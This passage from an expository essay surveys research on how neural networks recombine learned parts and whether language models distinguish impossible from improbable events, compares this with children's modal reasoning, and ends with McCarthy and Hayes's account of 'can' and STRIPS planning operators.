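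*Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) reports similar evidence from DiT-XL/2, a larger image generator with 28 attention layers. In 15 of them, more than half of the attention went to positions within 32 places in the sequence of image pieces. But replacing all the attention with a purely local kind raised the model's FID, a measure of how far its images are from real ones, from 2.27 to 53.9. So local mosaics probably explain part of what such models do, and the rest depends on long-range connections that the original theory leaves out. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) still calls the mosaic account a potential mechanism and asks whether a universal theory is possible.

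### Learning a grammar from the bottom up

A mosaic is consistent only between neighboring patches. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) is about how many examples a diffusion model needs before its outputs also follow rules that govern the whole. The study used artificial grammars with several levels, in which each hidden symbol expands into a short string of symbols one level down.

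A tiny grammar of this kind has two hidden symbols. A can become *ab* or *ca*, and B can become *bb* or *ac*. A sentence is either A followed by B or B followed by A, so eight sentences are possible. Suppose a learner has seen *abbb*, *cabb* and *abac*. The pairs *ab* and *ca* both occur before *bb*, which suggests that they come from the same hidden symbol. If so, *ca* can also go before *ac*, and the learner can produce the new sentence *caac*. It also has some reason to avoid *abca*, which joins two versions of A.

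According to Favero and colleagues, diffusion models learn in much this way. They group strings that occur in similar contexts, then treat each group as a single symbol and repeat the process one level up. Higher levels take more data because the correlations that reveal them are weaker. The number of examples needed to learn the rules at level ℓ grows as

*v* × *m*^(ℓ+1)

where *v* is the number of symbols at each level and *m* is the number of ways to expand each hidden symbol. Take a grammar with eight symbols, each of which expands into a pair in four ways. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives:

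| Levels | Length of sentence | Examples needed | Grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 16 | 8,192 | 8.6 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |

When sentences double in length, a network needs only four times as many examples, while the number of grammatical sentences grows by far more. A network that has learned from a few thousand sentences could therefore produce billions of new ones.

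Favero and colleagues trained convolutional networks on different numbers of sentences, had each generate 1,024 new ones, and checked these against the rules at each level. The networks learned the levels in order, starting with the lowest, and the amount of data they needed grew as the formula predicts. With larger training sets, the networks' internal signals also became less sensitive to swapping one version of a hidden symbol for another. The networks were large enough to memorise their training sentences, so the researchers stopped training when performance on other sentences no longer improved. The implicit space therefore depended on when they stopped as well as on the architecture.

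The same order appeared with natural data. A text model trained on about 100 million tokens produced jumbled words. After a billion tokens it could combine nearby words but not write coherent sentences, and after ten billion its text was coherent over longer stretches. An image model first produced textures, then parts of objects, then whole scenes.

This is better evidence for the implicit approach than the mosaics are, because the networks learned from valid examples alone to avoid combinations that the grammar forbids. But the set-up makes missing combinations unusually informative. All the expansions of a symbol are equally likely, and the training sentences are a random sample of the grammatical ones. In the four-level grammar, 8,192 sentences contain 65,536 pairs at the lowest level. The grammar allows 32 different pairs there, so each appears about 2,000 times on average, and the 32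 forbidden pairs never appear. A learner can therefore safely conclude that a missing pair is forbidden, whereas the naturalist with her thousand moths could not safely rule out blue ones.

### Measuring whether outputs are valid, new and varied

Most language models learn by *next-token prediction*, in which the model sees the correct beginning of a text and predicts the next token. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested how well this prepares a model to invent things. Their score for a batch of outputs is

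(number of different outputs that are valid and absent from the training data) / (total number of outputs)

If a model produces 100 outputs, of which 30 are invalid, 40 are copies of training examples, and the remaining 30 include only 20 different ones, it scores 20/100 = 0.2.

In *sibling discovery*, one of four tasks, a graph links parents to children, and each example lists two children followed by their shared parent. The model never sees the graph and has to produce new trios of the same form. *Triangle discovery* asks for three points that are all linked to one another. In the other two tasks, the model has to write a list of links that would form a circle or a line if put in the right order. A list that differs from an earlier one only in the names of its points does not count as new.

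Nagarajan and colleagues think next-token prediction encourages a shortcut. In the sibling discovery task, the parent comes last, so the model learns to infer it from the two children. This is easy, but it doesn't train the model to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children, so it has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 10 parents of 50 children each, there are 500 links between parents and children but 24,500 ordered pairs of siblings.

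They compared this with two kinds of training in which the model predicts many tokens at once. *Teacherless* training hides the correct beginning, so the model can't use the shortcut. A text diffusion model starts with every token masked and fills them in over several steps. Adding teacherless training for Gemma, a language model with two billion weights, raised its score nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks. A small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. Teacherless training helped small models much less, and sometimes not at all. Next-token models did badly mostly because they repeated their training data.

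Nagarajan and colleagues also put a string of random characters before each training example and a new one before each output. The strings were unrelated to the examples, yet the model then gave varied outputs even when it always chose the most probable next token. They say they do not understand why this works.

The same Gemma model produced much more new output when trained differently, so architecture alone does not determine a network's implicit space. The size of the effect outside these puzzles is uncertain. In a preliminary test on summarising news articles, the larger models trained to predict many tokens wrote only slightly more varied summaries. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning or models that reason at length before answering. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow with more training data.

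They also note that every new output in their tasks follows the same rules as the training examples. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes between combining familiar ideas, exploring what a set of rules allows, and transforming the rules. The four tasks include simple forms of the first two but not the third.

### Latent and explicit hypothesis spaces

Supporters of explicit representation could object that these networks had hypothesis spaces all along. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, accepts this but separates two meanings of the term. A learner's *latent* hypothesis space contains everything it could come to represent, while its *explicit* hypothesis space contains the hypotheses it currently holds and can compare. She compares the learner to a typewriter with unlimited paper. The typewriter's latent space includes *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. Its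 explicit space contains only the pages someone has already typed, which are the only ones a reader can edit or burn.

Perfors argues that every learner must have a latent space. Any explanation of how a learner added a new hypothesis to that space must describe a process, and everything that process could produce forms a larger latent space, which already included the hypothesis. Jerry Fodor used similar reasoning to draw a much more drastic conclusion, that people cannot learn new concepts at all. Perfors thinks the useful questions are how large the latent space is and how strongly the learner favours some parts of it.

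In a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis about how to produce outputs. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes the structure of a deep network as defining a space of theories in this way. All the settings are possible from the start, and training only changes which one the network uses. This latent space is vast, but ordinary training works with one setting at a time, adjusting it slightly to reduce the network's errors. It does not compare two settings to find where their outputs differ. An engineer can compare two hypotheses by training two networks and keeping the better one, but that comparison takes place outside both networks.

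The difference matters when the data fit more than one hypothesis. After seeing one black image and one white one, a learner with explicit hypotheses might consider both "every image is a single colour" and "any mosaic of black and white patches can occur". Only the second allows stripes, so the learner could ask to see more images before producing any of its own. Kamb and Ganguli's local model produces stripes without comparing hypotheses.

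### The associationist and rationalist readings

*Associationism* is the view that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that deep learning supports a modest version of this view. Language models, image generators and game-playing programs all learn largely by slightly correcting their weights after each error, and none needs an explicit list of hypotheses. Critics of neural networks used to say that such a mechanism was too weak for structured thought, but Rothschild considers that argument no longer plausible.

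Rothschild quotes the best-known statement of the rationalist alternative, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. They held that some learning is theory construction, done by "framing hypotheses and evaluating them against evidence". Rationalists today can reply to the success of deep learning in two ways, and Rothschild concedes much of both replies.

One reply is that much of a network's ability to produce new combinations comes from its architecture. Convolution forces a network to treat every small area of an image in the same way, a substantial assumption that the network did not learn from experience. The mosaic theory supports this reply, because a network without locality could solve the training task by copying training images. But if Lukoianov and colleagues are right about the source of locality, some of it also comes from experience.

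The other reply is that small corrections do not lead to every kind of theory. According to Rothschild, deep networks trained on observations of physical systems still do not recover Newton's laws. DreamCoder found many physical laws, but it did so by searching an explicit space of programs.

The grammar experiments show that new valid combinations don't require explicit hypotheses, so the associationists have the stronger case on this point. This doesn't settle how a trained system works in use. Rothschild points out that associationist training can produce a system whose behaviour looks more like reasoning than conditioning. For example, a language model that writes down three possible explanations and checks each against the evidence has an explicit hypothesis space in Perfors's sense, even though it learned to do this through small corrections to its weights.

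### Which combinations the world forbids

A model can recombine parts it has learned without representing which combinations are possible. Suppose the black image and the white one came from a camera pointed at a blank wall, with the light off and then on. Stripes would then be impossible, and the local model would generate images that could never occur. If the two images came from a collection of flags, stripes would be possible, and the model would fail to generate any stripe one pixel wide. The model produces the same mosaics in both cases because its training data is the same.

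Local consistency also does not separate the impossible from the unusual. Three-legged trousers are unusual, but a tailor could make them. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three straight beams that could not be joined as shown, although each corner looks like an ordinary joint. A network that checks only small neighbourhoods of an image could produce either. Whether larger networks have internal signals that distinguish the two is a separate question.

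Favero and Nagarajan wrote the rules themselves, so they could check which outputs were valid. Their networks could learn these rules because the training examples were a fair sample of what the rules allowed. But the drone company from the previous section has only 12 drones, which can show at most 12 of the 14 allowed combinations of lift mechanism and body size. At least two allowed combinations are therefore missing from the record, along with the forbidden one, flapping wings on a large body. A network trained on those drones might well propose all the missing combinations, or none of them.

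## Telling the impossible from the unlikely

A record of twelve drones gives a network little to learn from, but language models train on physics lessons, repair manuals and arguments about why some invention will never work. A model could learn from this text the difference between what cannot happen and what seldom does. Or it might learn only which words tend to appear together, and its output on most sentences would look the same either way.

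The difference between the impossible and the unlikely becomes clear when the usual option is missing. In a story that the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson used in 2000, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and wants to stuff an old sweater to use instead. Clothes are the obvious filling. Leaves are an odd choice but would work, while water would not. People rated leaves as more sensible than water, and anyone relying on a machine to improvise would want it to make the same distinction.

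### Four kinds of event

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, sort events into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Chilling a drink using... |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | possible and common | ice |
| Improbable | possible but uncommon | snow |
| Impossible | breaks a law of nature | fire |
| Inconceivable | makes no sense as a description of any world | yesterday |

The last two rows roughly follow Sloman's distinction between what is not really possible and what is not even conceivable. The sentence about fire is clear but seems to describe something physically impossible, while yesterday is not the kind of thing anyone can use on a drink.

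Even the claim that a flame can't chill a drink is debatable, because the propane refrigerators in camper vans use one to do so. The researchers' labels record what people ordinarily take to be possible, so a label can be wrong if there is a mechanism nobody had considered.

### Comparing the probabilities of sentences

The simplest test compares the probabilities that a language model gives to whole sentences. If these probabilities reflect what is possible, a sentence about an unlikely event should get a higher probability than a similar sentence about an impossible event.

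Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the..." can end in five ways. The typical ending is "doctor". A patient or a guest could discover a cure but seldom does. A medication or a stamp cannot, because only a living thing can discover anything. Patients and medications are also obviously related to diseases and cures, while guests and stamps are not.

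A model gets a pair right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Each comparison used 154 English pairs, and 40 models scored as follows:

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5% to 100% |
| doctor | medication | 85.8% to 98.1% |
| patient | stamp | 87.1% to 98.7% |
| patient | medication | 69.0% to 79.4% |
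| guest | stamp | 68.4% to 84.5% |
| guest | medication | 16.8% to 42.6% |

The models did well when the possible event was also typical. When it was unusual and only the impossible word suited the topic, as with "guest" against "medication", every model did worse than guessing. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion weights, scored lowest, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability in about five out of every six pairs. In a similar comparison of 57 Mandarin pairs, scores ranged from 22.4% to 50%.

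Michaelov and colleagues also found that models did better when the possible word was more typical, more closely related to the rest of the sentence or more common in general. They did worse when the impossible word had more of these properties. All three properties help predict what comes next in a text, which is the task the models learned.

More training doesn't fix this. Michaelov and colleagues tracked the Pythia models' progress using copies saved throughout training. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, rose from 43% to 92% on comparisons like doctor against medication, but fell from 46% to 29% on comparisons like guest against medication.

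A low probability can also come from bad grammar. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) changed the ending of sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" to "cold beer", "cold tears", "cold laptops" or "water cold". Only the last is ungrammatical. Endings like "cold laptops" consistently lowered the probability more than the ungrammatical endings did, and endings like "cold tears" lowered it about as much. The researchers had predicted that the ungrammatical endings would lower it most, because only those break a rule of English. So nobody could tell from the probability alone whether a sentence was ungrammatical, absurd or just strange.

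These results concern the probabilities that models assign to sentences, not the answers they would give to questions. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately used models without the later training that turns them into assistants, and all their impossible sentences described a lifeless thing doing something only a living thing can do. A current assistant would almost certainly answer that a medication cannot discover a cure. The results do show that we cannot tell whether an event is possible just from the probability a model assigns to a sentence describing it.

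### Directions inside the network

A model could still represent the distinction elsewhere, in its internal states. As the model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is the model's internal state at that layer and token, and one can treat it as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Lepori and colleagues looked for directions in this space that lead from one category of event to another. They call them *modal difference vectors*, "modal" meaning to do with possibility and necessity. To find the vector for improbable and impossible events, they did the following:

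1. Take pairs of similar sentences, one improbable and one impossible, and run each through the model.
2. Record the internal state at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the impossible sentence's state from the improbable sentence's state.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs.

If one pair is about cakes and another is about cars, anything specific to cakes or cars should mostly cancel out, leaving what the pairs have in common.

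To classify a new pair, they multiply each sentence's state by the vector, number by number, and add up the results. They label the sentence with the higher total improbable and the other impossible. Suppose each state had only two numbers, with states (3, 1) and (1, 2) for the first pair and (4, 0) and (2, 3) for the second. The differences are (2, −1) and (2, −3), so the vector is their average, (2, −2). A new sentence with state (5, 4) gets 5 × 2 − 4 × 2 = 2, and its partner with state (3, 3) gets 3 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 0, so they would label the first improbable and the second impossible.

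The distinction may be clear in one layer and absent from another, so Lepori and colleagues chose the layer by repeatedly building the vector from four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest.

All six vectors, one for each pair of categories, came from a single collection of sentences and were then tested on others. The impossible events in the original collection break physical laws, as when someone bakes a cake inside a freezer. One of the other collections also includes biological impossibilities, such as being born with two wings. The inconceivable events include someone baking a cake inside a sigh in the original collection and a laptop buying a teacher in others.

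In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors distinguished every pair of categories in the new collections at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on sentences chosen to be misleading, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" paired with the same sentence ending in "traveler". These sentences come from the same experiment as Michaelov's English pairs, and Gemma 2 9B was one of the models tested. So the models held usable information about which of these sentences was wrong, even though they often gave the wrong one a higher probability.

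Michaelov and colleagues label "a microscope funding research" impossible, but Lepori and colleagues label it inconceivable. Only one of the new collections has examples that are impossible in the narrower sense of breaking a law of nature. None of the new collections has both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the vector between those two categories has passed tests only on the collection it came from.

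In models with fewer than two billion weights, the vectors worked less well, and sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. Size seems to be one reason for the difference between smaller and larger models, but better training data may also explain part of it. Four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the larger models were all several years newer.

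Lepori and colleagues also found that the distinctions emerged in a consistent order, whether they compared smaller models with larger ones, earlier layers with later ones, or earlier stages of one model's training with later ones. The models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Unfortunately, a planner needs that last distinction once the ordinary options have run out.

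### Cleaning a cloud

People do not always agree about what is possible, and Lepori and colleagues checked whether the vectors could predict how they divide. They measured where each sentence falls along three of the vectors, then fitted a formula that turns those three numbers into the share of people who call the event possible. To predict the answers for one event, they fitted the formula to all the others. They did the same with sentence probability in place of the vectors. Some of the results for Gemma 2 9B were:

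| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes a car from a cloud, while the vectors put them at opposite ends. These rows are illustrations, but the vectors also fitted people's answers better across three sets of data. Part of their advantage could have come from supplying three numbers instead of one, so Lepori and colleagues also tested three other directions in the same space, some of them random, and these did worse.

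The formula learned from people's answers how to use the vectors, so the figure of 9% for clouds does not come from the model alone. An answer can also agree with people's judgments and still be wrong. A single well-established case shows that something is possible, regardless of how many people believe it is. Only 53% of respondents said that someone could stay awake for five days, but a Californian student called Randy Gardner stayed awake for eleven in the winter of 1963–64.

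The largest model in these three studies had 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the leading models of 2026. Outsiders would struggle to run them, because reading a model's internal states requires its weights, which most of the companies do not release. Newer models probably separate the categories more cleanly in their internal states. Their sentence probabilities are less likely to have improved, given what happened to Pythia.

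### Impossible, or badly put together?

A direction that separates two groups of sentences may reflect some other systematic difference between them, rather than the property the experimenters used to sort them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) raises this concern about directions that separate true statements from false ones, and identifies one case in which the direction depended on a statement's polarity (whether it affirms or denies something).

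The obvious alternative explanation for vectors that seem to represent impossible events is that they might measure only how well the words in a sentence fit together. Sentences about baking rarely mention freezers and never describe putting a cake in a sigh. The vectors could therefore place probable sentences at one end of a scale and inconceivable ones at the other without representing impossibility.

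Lepori's results are consistent with this reading. The researchers compared the vectors with people's ratings of sentences. The vector separating probable from improbable events closely tracked how likely people thought an event was. The vector separating improbable from impossible events correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, how easy the event is to imagine, whether the sentence makes sense and whether it is grammatical. If that vector represented only the laws of nature, it should not correlate with ratings of grammar.

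They also added the vectors to the internal states of two models while the models completed 30 unfinished sentences. This technique, called *steering*, tests whether the vectors affect what the models do. Some completions changed as hoped. "Someone fed the child with a..." normally continued with a spoon, but after steering towards the impossible it continued with a new song or a video game. Other completions were not what they had hoped for. "Someone measured the furniture using a..." continued with a laser, which can measure furniture, and "Someone treated the wound using a..." continued with "Japanese" and the number 3.

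In their numerical check, the unsteered model gave the steered text a lower probability, and the drop was larger for text steered towards impossible than towards improbable. A vector that merely made the language stranger would pass this check too. They also steered only from probable towards each of the other categories, so they did not test the direction between improbable and impossible. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

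Changing that particular direction and seeing what else changes would give better causal evidence. One experiment would erase the direction by removing the part of each internal state that lies along it. If the direction carries a concept of impossibility, the model should then get worse at judging whether an odd plan can work, while its grammar and its estimates of how common things are should stay about the same.

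Another test would try to make the model treat a possible case as impossible. If a model is working out how Marissa should stuff her sweater, shifting its state for "leaves" towards the impossible should make it reject leaves and look for something else. If it produces garbled text instead, the direction is more likely to be about language.

The test sentences should also separate coherence from possibility. "She walked from Paris to Rome before lunch" and "Somebody has found the largest prime number" read smoothly but describe impossible things, while a clumsy sentence about drying socks with a bicycle pump may describe something that works. If a story begins by explaining that clouds are solid and get dusty, "clean a cloud" ought to move to the possible side, even though its wording hasn't changed. A direction that passed all these tests would be hard to explain as a measure of coherence.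 As a step towards this, Lepori and colleagues suggest checking the vectors on controlled sets of sentences that break different physical laws.

### Children who call the unlikely impossible

Young children also have trouble telling the impossible from the unlikely. In the first experiment of *Improbable or impossible?* (2007), Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether various extraordinary events could happen in real life. The children agreed with the adults that impossible events, such as walking through a brick wall or turning applesauce back into an apple, could not happen. But four- to six-year-olds mostly said that nobody could keep a zebra as a pet, grow a beard down to their toes or drink onion juice. Eight-year-olds accepted more of these events, though far fewer than adults.

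*Denying the possible*, a review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), reports that many other experiments have found the same thing, including some in China and Iran. The finding extends to unfamiliar machines, such as voice changers and motion detectors, and even to breaking rules. For example, many young children deny that anyone could wear pyjamas to school.

The children's only mistake is to judge possible events impossible, so they undergenerate, in the sense used earlier for theories and notations. These language models can err in the other direction, by assigning a higher probability to a sentence about an impossible event than to one about a possible event, so calling them childlike would be misleading.

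One exception seems especially relevant to Sloman. Children who see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one generally understand that someone reaching in without looking could pull out the red one. Goulding and colleagues point out that the bag displays every possible outcome, so the child only has to reason about the outcomes, not come up with them. With the zebra, nobody has laid out how a person might come to own one.

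No theory yet fully explains why children so often deny that improbable events are possible. One suggestion is that they look for a precedent. Goulding and Friedman, in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, told 120 children aged four to six an ordinary or an improbable fact and then asked about a related improbable event. Children were more willing to accept an event that resembled one they knew about. Looking for a precedent is a sensible way to extend experience, but it would have been little help in 1958 to someone who had never heard of a maser and had to judge whether a laser was possible.

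Children, like language models, may distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones even when one kind of response doesn't show it. Four-year-olds tend to call both impossible, but those who heard a story full of improbable events chose to continue it with another improbable event rather than an impossible one. WBHM's *Impossible, you say?* describes toddlers who got an object called a "blick" from a machine that appeared to contain none. Many were visibly astonished, and they usually remembered the blick's name afterwards.

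### Imagining one outcome or marking two as possible

Knowing that an event could happen is different from preparing for two events that could not both happen. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested this kind of preparation with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The experimenter drops a reward in at the top, and it falls out of one of two exits at the bottom. Anyone who sees that it could come out of either exit will put a hand under each.

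Children of two and a half almost always cover one exit and miss the reward about half the time. By four, most cover both from the first trial. Some younger children learn to cover both after several attempts, but that could be trial and error. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* recounts that Redshaw, Suddendorf and their colleagues also tested 14 apes and monkeys. Five covered both exits at some point without any training, but all five then went back to covering one. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* found that elephants did about as well as two-year-olds.

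Leahy and Carey's explanation, in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, is that a creature with only a *minimal* representation of possibility imagines the ball coming out on the left and then takes this as a fact. Nothing in its mind marks the outcome as merely possible. A creature with a *modal* representation marks "left" and "right" as separate possibilities and does not yet believe either one.

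Minimal representations are often good enough. In Leahy and Carey's example, a young chimpanzee looking for its mother can guess where she is, go there, and guess again if she isn't there. Single guesses fall short when someone has to take two possibilities into account at once. A waiter who has forgotten whether a customer asked for milk or cream can bring both, but no series of single guesses would lead him to do that.

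Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, tested the idea with three chests. The experimenter hides one coin in a chest that stands alone and another in one of a pair, without showing which. The single chest is therefore the only sure choice. In the first study, 24 three-year-olds picked one chest to open. In the second, another 24 threw one chest away and got whatever was in the other two. In the third, 24 more threw one away and then picked from the two that remained. Each strategy predicts a different pattern:

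| Strategy | Picks the sure chest from three | Throws away one of the pair | Picks the sure chest from the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a side at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Imagines one outcome and believes it | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Marks both outcomes as possible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Three-year-olds (estimated)* | *62%* | *89% and 81%* | *51%* |

The second row fits best. A child who believes she knows where both coins are will throw away the chest she thinks is empty, and then see no reason to prefer either of the other two. One boy explained his decision this way, pointing out the two chests that a coin "went in". The 62% is higher than the 50% this strategy predicts, but if about four children in five followed it and one in five followed the third, the expected figure would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%.

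A child who uses a word for possibility may not yet understand it. Children start saying "maybe" at two or three, but Leahy and colleagues report that they begin to understand such words as adults do only after they turn four. Even then, most four-year-olds say that an event that only might happen has to happen.

### Objections from infants and apes

Several findings count against such a late start. In *Thinking about possibilities*, Redshaw and Ganea (2022) describe pupil-size measurements suggesting that 14-month-olds can represent two incompatible possibilities at once. The researchers who took these measurements think that young children understand possibilities well enough but are poor at planning and deciding. Redshaw and Ganea mention another interpretation, in which infants have both possibilities available only implicitly and cannot reason about how they relate. Recordings from rats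 approaching a fork in a maze raise the same issue. Their brain cell activity seems to represent both the left and right paths, but this does not establish that a rat understands it can take only one.

Performance also depends on the task. *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* cites a version with gumball machines, in which three-year-olds successfully choose a container that will certainly give them what they want over one that only might. One proposal is that the tasks differ in how much control the child has over the outcome, and that people first think about possibility as what they can do.

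In another study, children between two and a half and three did as well on a modified task with four containers as five-year-olds had done on earlier versions. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues replicated this result in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, but the success disappeared when they made the same changes to the simpler task with three containers. This pattern is hard to explain if the original tasks were just too demanding.

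Three-year-olds clearly fail to use the idea of mere possibility in some situations where it would help them, but we don't yet know whether they lack the idea. The distinction applies to any system that predicts by imagining outcomes, so it is useful even if Leahy and Carey are wrong about the age at which children acquire it.

### An equivalent test for a machine

Suppose someone asks a language model a hundred times where the ball will come out, and it answers "left" fifty times and "right" fifty times. Its probabilities cover both exits, but each answer commits to one, as the younger children do. A model might instead reply correctly that the ball could come out of either exit, but it may be repeating text from its training data. Three-year-olds who say "maybe" show that using the right words is not enough to establish that a speaker represents both possibilities.

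A fair test would therefore look at what a system does. It should use an unfamiliar mechanism in a simulated workshop, because anyone can read about forked tubes and chests. The system would have to place its catchers before anything happened, with almost no penalty for using a second one. Only the first attempt would count, to rule out trial and error. The three-chest sequence of picking, throwing away and picking again would then help to identify a system that had settled on one imagined outcome.

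A system could fail for reasons unrelated to how it represents possibility, such as difficulty using two catchers at once. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* raises a similar doubt about children, who may struggle to prepare for several outcomes even when all of them are certain. A control task that releases two balls at once into two separate tubes would settle this. If a system covers both exits in that task but only one exit of a forked tube, its difficulty is with uncertainty rather than with using two catchers.

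Another version would separate possibility from frequency. The system watches 20 balls go through each of two forked tubes, and all of them come out on the left. A diagram shows that one tube has a solid plug in its right branch, while the other has a loose flap that usually sends balls left but can swing the other way. A system that only counts outcomes can't tell the tubes apart, which is the zero-count problem again. If missing a ball is bad enough, a system that represents what each mechanism allows will guard the right-hand exit of the second tube but not the first.

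A test modelled on Shtulman and Carey's questions would also be useful. It would ask whether strange methods for doing a practical job could work. Some would work despite sounding silly, and others would sound plausible but break a physical law. A simulator or a real trial would determine which methods work, so the answers would not depend on anyone's intuitions. Rejecting a workable method and accepting an impossible one need separate scores, because a system that rejected every strange method would never make the second error.

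If a system passed, researchers with access to its weights could look for the internal state that distinguishes "it might come out on the right" from "it will come out on the right". If they changed that state from "might" to "will", the system should move its catcher to the right-hand exit when it has only one, and stop using a second when it could have two.

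## Planning with actions never tried

Covering two exits takes one decision, but most plans combine several actions, perhaps in an order nobody has used before. A planner therefore needs a way to work out what it *can* do, as well as what it has done or will do.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, give an exact definition of "can". They treat the world as a set of connected machines. At each step, a machine's state and the signals it receives determine its next state, so only one history will happen. They then imagine replacing one machine's output with other signals. The machine can bring about a condition if some sequence of those signals would eventually make the condition true, whether or not the machine would actually send them.

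Their example has three machines, all starting in state 0. Machine 1 sends a 2 on the first step and a 1 on every later step. Machine 3 always sends 0, though its wire could also carry a 1. Machine 2 adds to its own state whatever machine 1 sends, plus twice whatever machine 3 sends. Its state therefore runs 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, and is never 1. But machine 1 *can* put machine 2 in state 1 by sending a 1 on the first step. Machine 3 cannot, because machine 1 sends a 2 on that step and machine 3 can only add to it.

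Someone who watched these machines for a million steps would find no exception to the rule that machine 2 is never in state 1. The record would not show that machine 1, but not machine 3, could break the rule, because that depends on how machine 2 responds to signals it never receives. This example makes Sloman's case for planners precise, although the response rules need not be built in, since a learner might have picked them up from other runs.

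What a person or machine can do also depends on where one cuts the wires. If the cut is at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some movement of the joints would achieve it. If the cut is at the nerves leading to the muscles, the muscles' limits rule out the jump. The person can still ride a unicycle without having learned, because the right nerve signals would keep it upright. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best notion of "can". An engineer who cuts at a robot's motors will say the robot can do things that its own software could never make it do.

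### Operators

To search for plans, a program needs the response rules in a convenient form. McCarthy and Hayes wrote them as laws about the results of actions. For example, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, using the key results in a situation where the safe is open. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, stored such laws as *operators*. An operator lists an action's preconditions, along with the facts the action makes true and those it makes false. The planner assumes all other facts stay the same.

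McCarthy and Hayes mention a standard puzzle in which a monkey wants some bananas that hang out of reach, and there is a box in the room. Three operators are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| push the box from *x* to *y* | monkey and box at *x*, monkey on the floor | monkey and box at *y*, no longer at *x* |
| climb the box | monkey beside the box, on the floor | monkey on the box |
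| grab the bananas | monkey on the box, box under the bananas | monkey has the bananas |

Suppose the bananas hang in the centre of the room, and the monkey and the box are at the window. According to the records, the monkey has often pushed the box between the window and the door, and has climbed it in both places. The box has never been in the centre.

The planner can work backwards from the goal. Grabbing the bananas requires the monkey to be on the box in the centre. Climbing achieves that if the monkey and the box are already there, and pushing the box from the window gets them there. The plan is therefore to push, climb and grab:

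| After | Box | Monkey | Bananas | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | window | on the floor | hanging | yes |
| push | centre | on the floor | hanging | no |
| climb | centre | on the box | hanging | no |
| grab | centre | on the box | with the monkey | no |

A frequency table lists the last three states with a frequency of zero. The planner reaches them because its pushing operator has two variables, *x* and *y*, that can stand for any two places. It can also reject a plan that starts with climbing, because the monkey must be on the floor to push.

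Those blanks can also let the operator cover pushes that would fail. If a drain between the window and the centre would trap the box, the operator is wrong about this push, and more search won't reveal the error. Somebody has to add a precondition about drains, and probably others about wet floors and broken boxes.

### Plans that can work and plans that must

Each operator above has one definite result. When results vary, a plan that can succeed may also fail. Suppose a robot has to get through a door that a caretaker may have bolted. Turning the knob unbolts the door if it is bolted and bolts it if it is not.

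| Plan | Door not bolted | Door bolted |
|---|---|---|
| push | opens | stays shut |
| turn the knob, push | stays shut | opens |
| push, turn the knob, push | opens | opens |
| look, turn the knob only if bolted, push | opens | opens |

The first two plans might succeed, while the last two are guaranteed to. The third works even if the robot never finds out whether the caretaker bolted the door.

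Now suppose that pushing the door while it is bolted triggers an alarm that seals the building. The third plan then fails if the door is bolted, and every other fixed sequence fails either when the door is bolted or when it isn't. Only the plan that includes looking is sure to work. McCarthy and Hayes defined "can" separately for these situations. One definition requires a single sequence of outputs that succeeds whatever signals arrive from outside, and the other allows the outputs to depend on what the machine receives. They did not know which was better.

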